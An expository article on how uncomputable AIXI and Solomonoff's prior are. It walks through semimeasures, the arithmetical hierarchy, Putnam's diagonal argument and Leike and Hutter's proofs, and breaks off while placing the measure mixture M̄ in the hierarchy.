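# How uncomputable AIXI is, and why its hypothesis class cannot contain the agent itself

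## What are AIXI and the scale on which incomputability is measured?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect more of a numerical reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define how a machine should act in an unknown world if it had unlimited computing power. He combined two older ideas in AIXI. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, assigns a weight to every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. Expectimax search, a standard planning method, evaluates every sequence of actions and outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

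No computer program can reproduce AIXI's choices, however fast the computer. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) measures how uncomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, a classification from mathematical logic that ranks problems by how much more than ordinary computation they require.

### The cycle of action and percept

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, also from a finite set. The percept consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history, including histories that never occur. An environment assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the agent's latest action.

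AIXI's setting is much more general than the usual one. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that most of the field assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Many results also assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. AIXI's setting makes neither assumption, so a percept at step 1,000 may depend on an action at step 3, and one wrong action may make all later reward unattainable.

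The interaction can go on for ever, so the sum of rewards may be infinite. A discount function γ prevents this by giving each step t a non-negative weight γ(t), with a finite total. Γₜ is the total weight from step t onwards. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where the weight of step t is a constant below one raised to the power t. With a constant of 0.99, all steps 459 or more ahead together carry less than one per cent of the remaining weight. A finite lifetime of m steps is a special case, with weight one up to step m and zero afterwards. If rewards are bounded, the discount total is finite, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

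### Why probabilities may fall short of one

AIXI's environments come from programs, and programs can hang. Picture a machine that reads fair coin flips from an input tape and writes symbols one after another on an output tape, with no way to erase them. (The technical name is a monotone Turing machine.) Some sequences of flips make the machine print for ever. Others make it print seven symbols and then loop without ever reaching an eighth. For any finite string x, let ν(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. In ordinary probability theory ν(x) would equal the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a. Here the sum can be smaller, because the machine may print x and nothing more. A semimeasure is any function that satisfies these weaker conditions:

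$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

If both hold with equality everywhere, ν is an ordinary measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cautions that when ν assigns one to the empty string, ν(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x, and only the gap between the two sides of the inequality is the probability that it stops exactly at x.

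*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. Over the alphabet of 0 and 1, let the empty string have value 1 and every string of length n ≥ 1 have value 2^(−(n+1)). The strings "0" and "1" then get 1/4 each, and the missing 1/2 is the probability that the sequence ends before its first symbol. Otherwise, the sequence continues forever as a series of fair coin flips.

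Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs hang and which define true measures. A mixture over the whole list therefore has to include the programs that hang, although keeping only true measures would be tidier.

The meaning of the missing probability is less settled. Read literally, it is the chance that the environment ends, which for the agent amounts to death. It can also be read as ignorance about what comes next, because the hypothesis has run out of predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they develop the ignorance interpretation in detail. Leike and Hutter speak informally of environments that "end", but their proofs do not depend on either interpretation.

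### The hypothesis class and the universal mixture

For an agent, the semimeasure has to take actions as inputs. ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar shows that ν assigns no probability to the actions. The environment must be chronological, meaning a percept cannot depend on later actions.

AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives positive prior weight, consists of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. The printing machine shows why this condition is natural. We can estimate ν(x) by running the machine on more and more sequences of coin flips, for longer and longer, and adding up the probability of those that have already produced x.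 The estimate never falls because the machine cannot erase what it has printed. The class contains every computable environment and many that are not computable.

Each environment ν corresponds to a machine and is identified by that machine's number on a systematic list of all machines. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints this number and halts. AIXI gives ν a prior weight w(ν) proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν), so each extra bit halves the weight. Program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can simulate all others. "AIXI" therefore refers to a family of agents, one for each choice. This matters because some incomputability results hold for every universal machine and others only for a specially constructed one.

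The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all environments in the class:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here e₁:ₜ denotes the percepts from step 1 to step t, and the actions are abbreviated the same way. Learning is ordinary Bayesian updating inside this sum. After a history, the weight of ν is its prior weight multiplied by the probability ν gave to the percepts and divided by the probability ξ gave to them. Suppose one environment gives each percept that arrives a probability of one half, and a second, whose description is ten bits longer, gives each of them probability 1. The second starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller, but its relative weight doubles at each step, so the two are equal after ten steps.

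The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable and chronological, so it belongs to the class it sums over. It is not a measure, because some members of the class assign probabilities that sum to less than one, which makes the mixture's probabilities fall short of one as well. AIXI's beliefs therefore fit inside its own hypothesis class. This does not imply that its actions do, because choosing the best action takes more than the beliefs alone.

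### Dominance and realizability

One distribution dominates another if it is always at least some fixed positive fraction of the other. The mixture ξ dominates every environment ν in the class because ξ is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(ν) times ν. Therefore ξ is at least w(ν) times ν for every sequence of percepts and actions.

Distributions other than such mixtures can easily lack this property. For example, a fair coin does not dominate a coin that lands heads two times in three. The probability of a run of t heads under the fair coin is (3/4)^t times its probability under the biased coin, and this ratio eventually falls below any positive constant. The mixture dominates each ν in its class because its penalty relative to ν is a constant set by the prior, which does not change as the history grows.

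Solomonoff used dominance to prove a guarantee for pure prediction, where the learner watches a sequence and takes no actions. His prior plays the role of ξ here and dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures over sequences. Suppose the true source is a computable measure μ. The prior's total error is the sum, over every step of the infinite sequence and every possible next symbol, of the squared difference between its prediction and the true probability. Leike and Hutter cite Solomonoff's 1978 theorem that the expected total is at most K(μ) times the natural logarithm of √2, or about 0.35 per bit. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most about 347, so the predictions must converge to the true probabilities.

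Guarantees of this sort depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter observe that Bayesian agents typically work well only if it holds, and they consider it a rather weak assumption for AIXI because the class is so large.

### What the agent maximises

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the discounted reward that the policy can expect from the current history onwards. Its definition is recursive. If h is the history before step t and aₜ is the action that π takes after h, then

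$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h\,a_t)\,\Bigl[\gamma(t)\,r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h\,a_t e_t)\Bigr]$$

The value is the probability-weighted average, over the percepts that could come next, of each percept's reward plus the value of continuing from there. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If Γₜ is zero, no later reward counts, and the value is zero by convention.

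When ν is only a semimeasure, the probabilities in the sum may total less than one, and the missing part adds nothing. Rewards that arrive before the environment stops still count, and everything after that counts as zero. A toy environment from Wyeth and Hutter shows the effect. The agent has two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 2, and the weight of step t is 2 to the power −t. (Halving both rewards would bring them into the usual range without changing the comparison.) Whenever the agent takes the second action, the environment terminates with probability one half before giving the reward. A policy that always takes the first action has value 1. A policy that always takes the second has value 2/3, because the environment may terminate before each reward. The agent therefore prefers the smaller reward, although the only penalty for choosing the larger one is the chance of receiving no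 further rewards.

Hutter's original treatment instead used an "iterative" value function, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end and is harder to compute.

The optimal value after a history is the highest value that any policy can reach from there, and an optimal policy reaches it after every history. Writing out the alternation of choice and chance for the mixture ξ gives

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\,\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma(k)\,r_k\,\xi(e_{1:k}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

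where e₍<t₎ stands for the percepts before step t. At each "max" the agent takes the best action, and at each sum the formula averages over what the world might do. AIXI is a policy that is optimal for ξ: after every history it takes an action from which the optimal value under ξ is highest. Two actions may tie, and then either will do. The tie looks like a triviality, but deciding whether two real numbers are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two different ones, and much of AIXI's incomputability comes from there.

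The simpler agents that know their environment from the start are called AINU and AIMU. AINU is the optimal policy for an environment ν in the class, and AIMU is the optimal policy when that environment is also a true measure. AIXI is a special case of AINU because ξ is in the class, but not of AIMU, because ξ is not a measure.

### Three grades of computability

We can illustrate every grade with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program p ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program does this correctly for all p.

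Whether p stops within k steps is computable, because a program can run p for k steps and check. A real-valued function is computable if a program can approximate its value to any requested accuracy.

Let halt(p) be 1 if the program p eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. This function is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates of it that never decrease and that converge to the right value. The program starts with an estimate of 0, runs p, and changes the estimate to 1 if p stops. An estimate of 1 is final, but an estimate of 0 may mean either that p runs forever or that it will stop later. The function 1 − halt(p) is upper semicomputable, which means that its estimates converge in the same way but never increase.

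A function is in the third grade, limit computable, if some program produces estimates that converge to it, with no guarantee about their direction or speed. An example is the difference halt(p) − halt(q) for two programs p and q. The estimate starts at 0, goes up by one if p stops, and goes down by one if q stops. It changes at most twice, so it converges to the true value. Because it can move in either direction, an estimate along the way need not be a lower or upper bound on that value. The difference belongs to neither of the one-sided grades. If we could produce estimates of it that never fall, we could choose a p that stops and approximate 1 − halt(q) from below. We can also approximate halt(q) from below, so the two approximations together would solve the halting problem.

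Leike and Hutter compare the program for a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any moment and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program ran long enough, but in general nobody can know whether it did.

### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy extends these grades upwards without end. It classifies sets of natural numbers, and also sets of programs, strings and histories, since these can be encoded as numbers. Each class is defined by putting quantifiers, "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀), in front of a relation that a program can check, such as "p has stopped after k steps". A set is Σ⁰ₙ if it can be defined with n alternating quantifiers starting with ∃, and Π⁰ₙ if it can be defined with n starting with ∀. The complement of a Σ⁰ₙ set is Π⁰ₙ. A set is Δ⁰ₙ if it is both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ.

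| Class | Quantifiers | A set of programs p in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | ∃k | p stops: after some number k of steps it has halted |
| Π⁰₁ | ∀k | p never stops |
| Σ⁰₂ | ∃n ∀k | p prints only finitely many symbols: for some n, it has printed fewer than n after every k steps |
| Π⁰₂ | ∀n ∃k | p prints for ever: for every n, it has printed n symbols after some k steps |
| Σ⁰₃ | ∃i ∀n ∃k | there is an input i on which p prints for ever |
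| Π⁰₃ | ∀i ∃n ∀k | on every input i, p prints only finitely many symbols |

Only alternations between "there exists" and "for all" raise a set's level in the hierarchy. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge into one, and a bounded quantifier, such as "for all k up to 100", doesn't count because a program can check every case. Δ⁰₁ is the class of sets that a program can decide. Every Σ⁰ₙ and every Π⁰ₙ set is also Δ⁰ₙ₊₁, and each level contains sets that the levels below it do not.

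A formula defining a set gives only an upper bound on the set's level, since another definition might need fewer quantifiers. Hardness gives a lower bound. A set A is Σ⁰ₙ-hard if every Σ⁰ₙ set B reduces to it, meaning that some program converts each number k into a number f(k) that is in A exactly when k is in B. A method for deciding A could therefore be used to decide every set in Σ⁰ₙ. Π⁰ₙ-hardness is defined in the same way. A set is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and is hard for it.

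Deciding whether a program p prints for ever is Π⁰₂-hard, as a construction from one of Leike and Hutter's proofs shows. For any Π⁰₂ set B, there is a checkable condition on n, k and i such that n is in B exactly when every k has an i that meets the condition. For each n, we can build a program that starts at k = 0 and tries i = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the condition holds, then prints a symbol and repeats the search for the next k. If n is in B, every search succeeds and the program prints for ever; otherwise some search never ends and the output is finite. Deciding whether these programs print for ever would therefore decide membership in B. The same construction with an extra input i shows that the Σ⁰₃ set in the table is Σ⁰₃-hard.

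The ladder can also be described using oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of one kind. Post's theorem states that a set is Σ⁰ₙ exactly when a program with an oracle for a complete Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ set can list its members. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can therefore list the members of any Σ⁰₂ set, and it can decide exactly the sets in Δ⁰₂. To decide every set in Δ⁰₃, it needs a stronger oracle, such as one that answers whether any given program prints for ever.

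### The level of a function and of a policy

The hierarchy ranks sets, so Leike and Hutter first translate functions and policies into sets. They give a real-valued function f the level of the set of all pairs (x, q), with q rational, for which f(x) > q. If f is lower semicomputable, a program can produce estimates that only rise toward f(x), and it can confirm that f(x) > q by waiting until an estimate exceeds q. This condition takes a single ∃ (there exists an estimate above q), so lower semicomputable functions are Σ⁰₁. Upper semicomputable functions are Π⁰₁, computable functions are Δ⁰₁, and limit-computable functions are Δ⁰₂. They note that the results also hold for a slightly different definition of computability.

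To classify a policy, we treat it as the set of all pairs of a history and the action the policy chooses after it. Policies then fall only on the Δ levels. Suppose a program can confirm, whenever it is true, that the policy takes a certain action after a certain history. To confirm that the policy does not take action a, we can run the program on all the other actions in parallel until it confirms one. This eventually happens because the policy takes exactly one of finitely many actions. The same argument works at every level of the hierarchy.

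If a policy is Σ⁰₁-hard, someone who could look up its actions could solve the halting problem by checking which actions the policy takes on suitable histories.

A level is informative only if the object is infinite. For a fixed lifetime of m steps, only finitely many policies differ within the lifetime, so a finite table can list the optimal actions. Some program contains that table, even if nobody knows which program, so the optimal policy is trivially computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, therefore treat the lifetime as an input and ask for one procedure that works for every m.

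### Why Δ⁰₂ is the last level within reach of a program

A set is limit computable exactly when it is Δ⁰₂. To see why every limit computable set is Δ⁰₂, suppose that a program, given any x, outputs an endless stream of guesses, 1 for "in the set" and 0 for "not in the set", and eventually settles on the correct answer. Then x is in the set exactly when all guesses after some stage are 1, which is a Σ⁰₂ definition. Equivalently, x is in the set exactly when, for every stage, some later guess is 1, which is a Π⁰₂ definition. Since the set has both kinds of definition, it is Δ⁰₂.

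The converse also holds. If a set is Δ⁰₂, then membership and non-membership each have a definition of the form "there is an a such that for all b …". For any given x, exactly one of the two definitions is true, so only that one has a valid a. A program can list candidates for a from both definitions and test each against successive values of b, eliminating a candidate when it finds a counterexample. At each stage, it answers according to which definition the first remaining candidate in the list comes from. Every invalid candidate is eventually eliminated and the first valid one never is, so from some point on the answer is correct and no longer changes.

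No such procedure works for a set above Δ⁰₂, so an ordinary program needs the help of some halting oracle. One example is the set of programs that print forever. The obvious method is to answer "yes" after each new symbol and return to "no" during a long silence. If a program prints forever with longer and longer pauses, the answer never stops changing. Because the set is Π⁰₂-hard, no other method can settle on the correct answer for every program either.

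Leike and Hutter therefore hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary machine can approximate it and it is useless in practice. This requirement is reasonable but very weak, since it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. The estimate of halt(p), for example, becomes correct when p stops, and no computable formula bounds how long that takes, since such a formula would solve the halting problem. An agent that meets the requirement may still be far beyond any machine that anyone could build.

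### The agent and its worlds

AIXI considers every computable world, and the actual world may well be computable. Leike notes that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and pass through finitely many states in a given time. On that view, realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, looks safe even for the whole universe.

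The definition of AIXI places the agent outside the world. The agent sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, and the two do not interact in any other way. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and subject to its physics. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without considering that the game might be simulating them.

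None of the computable worlds AIXI considers can contain AIXI itself. A world that contains an agent has to produce the agent's actions, so if the world is computable, the agent's actions must be computable too. AIXI's actions are not, because if they were, some computable environments could simulate AIXI and reward every departure from its choices. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly place AIXI at a higher level of incomputability than the environments in its class.

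## Why can no computable program predict or act as AIXI does?

A diagonal argument proves that AIXI's actions are not computable. A simpler version applies to pure prediction, where a learner forecasts a sequence of bits and takes no actions. In both cases, we assume that some program computes the agent or the predictor, build a second program that runs the first and works against it, and derive a contradiction.

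### A sequence built to defeat the predictor

Under Solomonoff's prior, M, the probability of a string x is the chance that a universal monotone Turing machine fed random bits produces output beginning with x. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(1 | x) = M(x1)/M(x). M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ, meaning that M(x) ≥ w(μ)μ(x) for every x, where w(μ) is a positive constant that does not depend on x.

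Suppose that some program computes M. Leike and Hutter use it to define a sequence z, one bit at a time:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M(1 \mid z_{<t}) > \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to at most one, so the bit this rule chooses has probability at most one half. Multiplying these probabilities together shows that the first t bits of z have probability at most 2^(−t) under M.

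Dominance gives a lower limit. A program can print z by running the program for M, comparing the result with one half and printing the appropriate bit. There is therefore a computable measure μ that assigns probability 1 to z, and M must give the first t bits of z at least w(μ). Together,

$$2^{-t} \;\ge\; M(z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu) \;>\; 0$$

for every t, which is impossible because 2^(−t) eventually falls below any positive constant.

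If w(μ) = 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the upper limit after ten bits is 1/1,024, far above the lower limit. After 20 bits the two limits are equal, and M can still satisfy both if it gave each bit a probability of exactly one half. At step 21 the upper limit drops to 2^(−21), half the lower limit, so no value of M can satisfy both. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction. Since the program for z contains the program for M, if M's program is L bits long, the contradiction occurs after roughly L steps, plus a constant.

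If the program can only approximate M, it may never determine whether a probability is exactly one half. The argument still works if the program estimates both probabilities to within 0.05 and prints the bit with the lower estimate. That bit's true probability is at most 0.6, so the upper limit becomes 0.6^t, and with the same weight the contradiction comes at step 28.

As Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the same argument shows that the normalised prior is not computable either. This prior rescales M at each step so that the two probabilities add up to one.

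Every computable predictor has a computable sequence on which it never gives the next bit more than an even chance, ties aside. M avoids this only because it is not computable. The sequence z built from the actual M still exists, but the inequality above shows that no program prints it, so dominance does not imply that M learns it.

### Putnam's case against Carnap

The argument dates from 1963, a year before Solomonoff's theory. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to develop an inductive logic with a formula for how strongly any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam argued in an essay, later included in his collected papers as *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1979), that no such formula could match what a reasonably good judge of evidence achieves without one.

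Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument. Objects come in a fixed order, and each either has a certain property or lacks it, so the data form a sequence of bits. Putnam set two conditions:

1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the formula gives to the pattern's next instance must eventually rise above one half and stay there.
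2. If the data follow a computable pattern, it must be possible to compute how many further instances will push that probability above one half.

Later authors often replace the second condition with a stronger and simpler requirement, that the formula be computable. In that version, constructing z is the whole proof. Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

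Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that the objects came in any order, so Putnam's examples did not apply to them. He also rejected the first condition. One of Putnam's examples was a pattern in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations immediately before it. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods had to be able to as well. Neither of Carnap's replies works for Solomonoff's theory, because it is about ordered sequences and is meant to learn every computable pattern.

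Putnam also claimed that the hypothetico-deductive method does meet both conditions. This method keeps a list of hypotheses in the order people propose them, and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If a true computable hypothesis is ever proposed, the method will eventually adopt it and keep it.

Sterkenburg, building on 1994 work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, argues that the weak part of Putnam's case is that its method depends on somebody supplying the hypotheses. No program can list all computable sequences and nothing else, because a second program could then print a sequence that differs from the first on the list at position one, from the second at position two, and so on. That sequence would be computable but missing from the list. So if the list is part of the method, the method either misses some computable pattern or is not computable. If the list may come from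 outside, a Bayesian learner is entitled to the same help, and it will converge on any true hypothesis in the class it receives. Putnam's proof therefore shows a limit on all methods of prediction and does not reveal a problem with probabilities in particular.

### Why Solomonoff's theory does not get around the proof

The obvious candidate for a universal predictor is a weighted sum of all computable measures. It learns every computable pattern, but Solomonoff noted in 1964 that it is not computable. It therefore does not belong to the class it sums over.

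Solomonoff's other proposals, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, enlarge the class to include programs that may hang. A program can list all of these, since it does not have to check which ones hang. The diagonal construction then fails, because differing from the nth program on the list requires knowing its nth symbol, which may never come. This is why the lower semicomputable semimeasures, unlike the computable measures, have a universal member, one that dominates all the others.

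Sterkenburg considers this the most promising reply to Putnam, and treats the members of the class as rival prediction methods rather than theories about the world. M then does nearly as well as any of them on every possible sequence. A predictor's loss at each step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. If a rival has weight 2^(−20), M's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than 20 bits. A computable predictor has no such bound. On the sequence built against it, its loss is at least one bit per step, while a program that prints the sequence has zero loss, so the gap between them grows without limit.

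The trouble is that a prediction is a ratio. To predict the next bit we need M(x1)/M(x), and although we can approximate both numbers from below, their ratio may go up or down as the estimates improve. Sterkenburg uses a version of Putnam's original construction to prove that these ratios are not lower semicomputable:

- Suppose that a program could approximate the ratios from below. Feed M longer and longer runs of 1s until the program confirms that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen at some point, because the sequence of all 1s is computable and M learns it.
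- Now print a 0 instead, and go back to adding 1s until the program again confirms a probability above one half. It must do so, since a sequence that ends in 1s forever is still computable.
- Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which M expects the wrong bit infinitely often. But M's predictions converge on every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist.

Counting every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method also fails, even though the predictions are themselves limit computable, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*. Given a halting oracle, the simple construction of z works against any limit-computable predictor and produces a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. The same happens at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

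Sterkenburg also considers how we could use a predictor that we can only approximate. At each step, we must stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* likewise concludes that computable approximations lose universal convergence.) If no program can determine when to stop, then being able to approximate M does not let us obtain its predictions.

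Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which follows if a method must be something we could carry out, at least in principle. This doesn't show that M fails as a learner, because M still converges on every computable source and Putnam's argument doesn't undermine that guarantee. Sterkenburg objects to settling for the guarantee alone because the plain weighted sum of computable measures has it too, and that sum involves no programs that hang.

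### An environment that pays for disobedience

An agent can have incomputable beliefs and still act computably, because a program may be able to tell which of two actions has the higher value without computing either value. Showing that AIXI's actions are incomputable therefore takes a separate proof. Leike and Hutter prove in Theorem 23 that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior.

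Suppose some computable policy π is optimal for the mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter build an environment μ around it. μ has only one possible observation, so the agent learns only from its rewards. The reward is 0 as long as every action matches what π would do. At the first action that differs, the reward becomes 1 and stays at 1 whatever the agent does next.

**The environment is in AIXI's class.** Since π is assumed to be computable, a program can run μ by recording the history, computing π's action at each step and comparing it with the agent's action. So μ is computable, and because AIXI's class contains every computable environment, μ has a positive prior weight w(μ).

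**An agent that follows π in μ receives no reward.** Both π and μ are deterministic, so only one history can occur, in which π chooses every action and every reward is 0. The true value of following π is therefore 0 at every point in this history. Since μ computes π's actions only along this history, the proof needs only those actions to be computable.

**AIXI learns to expect nothing.** This step uses a theorem of Hutter's from 2005, on-policy value convergence. Suppose that a policy π acts in an environment μ in the class, and let h be the history so far. Then, with probability one,

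$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) \;\to\; 0$$

as the history grows. In other words, the mixture's estimate of how much reward π will bring converges to the truth, provided that π is the policy that the agent is actually following. The theorem gives no such guarantee for policies that the agent does not follow.

In this environment, we can see directly why the theorem holds. The probability that ξ assigns to the percepts so far cannot increase as the history grows, but dominance keeps it at or above w(μ), so it converges to a positive limit c. If its current value is p, then ξ assigns a probability of at least c/p to the rewards staying at 0 through any later step. The expected discounted reward from following π is therefore at most 1 − c/p, which goes to 0 as p approaches c.

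**Disobedience keeps its value.** Let π′ be a policy that follows π up to some step t and then takes a different action. In μ it receives a reward of 1 from then on, so its value there is 1. Its value under ξ is the average of its values in all the environments, each weighted by its posterior weight. None of these values is negative, so the contribution of μ alone is a lower limit:

$$V^{\pi'}_{\xi}(h) \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)\,\mu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}\;V^{\pi'}_{\mu}(h) \;\ge\; w(\mu)$$

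The last inequality holds because μ assigns the percepts so far a probability of 1, ξ assigns them at most 1, and the value of π′ in μ is 1. This step requires non-negative rewards, at least two actions, and a discount function that gives the future some weight at every step. A fixed finite lifetime violates the last condition, and the lifetime may end before the proof reaches a contradiction.

The lower limit holds because the agent never sees any evidence against μ. Suppose another environment always gives a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. It produces the same percepts as μ as long as the agent follows π, so the relative weights of the two environments can't change unless the agent deviates from π.

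**The contradiction.** By the third step, the value of following π under ξ eventually falls below w(μ). Because π is optimal for ξ, its value equals the optimal value V*, and therefore

$$w(\mu) \;>\; V^{*}_{\xi}(h) \;\ge\; V^{\pi'}_{\xi}(h) \;\ge\; w(\mu)$$

which is impossible. If w(μ) is again 2^(−20), a supposedly optimal agent ends up following a policy from which it expects less than a millionth of the maximum reward, although it expects more from doing something else. We can't name the step at which this happens, as we could in the prediction example, because the convergence theorem gives no rate.

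The proof doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. A different machine changes the weight w(μ), and so perhaps the time of the contradiction, but the weight stays positive. The proof also doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties between equally good actions, because π could be any optimal policy.

We can replace the value of following π with the optimal value in the last step only because π is exactly optimal. If π may fall short of the optimum by ε, the contradiction disappears whenever ε is at least w(μ), so Leike and Hutter use a different construction for nearly optimal policies.

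## How far from computable are Solomonoff's prior and the optimal AIXI policy?

Diagonal arguments prove that neither Solomonoff's prior nor AIXI is computable, but they don't establish how high each is in the arithmetical hierarchy. The most important boundary is Δ⁰₂, the highest level that an ordinary program can approach by successive guesses. Solomonoff's prior is in Δ⁰₂ as long as it includes programs that hang. AIXI's optimal policy is at most Δ⁰₃, and whether it is above Δ⁰₂ depends on how often two actions have exactly the same value.

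### Four versions of Solomonoff's prior

Because some programs hang, the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior M gives to x0 and x1 may add up to less than M(x). There are two ways to remove this shortfall:

- The normalised prior, M_norm, rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one.
- The measure mixture, M̄, which Péter Gács described in 1983, drops every program whose output ends. M̄(x) is the probability that the output begins with x and continues forever.

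M̄ still gives the empty string a probability below one, because a random program may hang. Dividing M̄ by that probability gives a fourth version, M̄_norm.

For each version we can ask for the probability of a whole string, or for the conditional probability that a string x continues in a certain way. Prediction needs the conditional probability. Leike and Hutter found these levels:

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
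|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂, neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁ |
| M̄ (endless output only) | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |
| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, neither Σ⁰₂ nor Π⁰₂ |

The upper bounds hold for every universal machine. For M̄ and M̄_norm, the lower bounds (the "not" and "neither" entries) hold only for specially built machines.

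### Why a ratio loses a level

As more programs finish printing, the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) only rise, but the prediction is their ratio, which can rise or fall. Suppose the current estimates are 0.006 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), so the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.6. Then a program of weight 0.002 prints x0. This raises only the denominator, and the prediction falls to 0.5. Next, a program of weight 0.003 prints x1, which raises both estimates, and the prediction returns to 0.6.

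The ratio is limit computable. The estimates of its numerator and denominator both converge, and M(x) is positive because some program prints x, so the quotient of the estimates converges to the ratio. But Sterkenburg's version of Putnam's construction proves that the ratio is not lower semicomputable. It is not upper semicomputable either, because when x is the empty string the ratio equals M, and M would be computable if we could approximate it from above as well as from below.

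M_norm is a product of such ratios, so it is also limit computable. It cannot have one-sided estimates, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one. If we had rising estimates for 00, 01 and 10, we could subtract them from one to get a falling estimate for 11. Rising estimates for all strings would therefore make M_norm computable, which the diagonal argument rules out.

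Normalising M does not make prediction harder to compute, since the conditional probabilities of M and M_norm are at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy. M_norm is never smaller than M, so it still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and predicts just as well.

### Why demanding endless output costs another level

M̄ is a limit of sums over longer and longer continuations:

$$\overline{M}(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sum_{y\text{ of length }n} M(xy)$$

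For each n, the sum is the probability that the machine prints x and then at least n more symbols. We can approximate each sum from below, but the sums fall as n grows, because some programs print n symbols after x and then no more. An estimate of M̄(x) can therefore be too low because some programs have not yet printed x, or too high because some that have printed it will later stop printing.

A program with a halting oracle can compute each sum to any accuracy, so it can produce estimates of M̄(x) that only fall. This places M̄ in Π⁰₂. The quantifiers also give Π⁰₂, because, except when M̄(x) = q, M̄(x) exceeds q if for every n there is a time by which programs of total weight above q have printed x and n more symbols.

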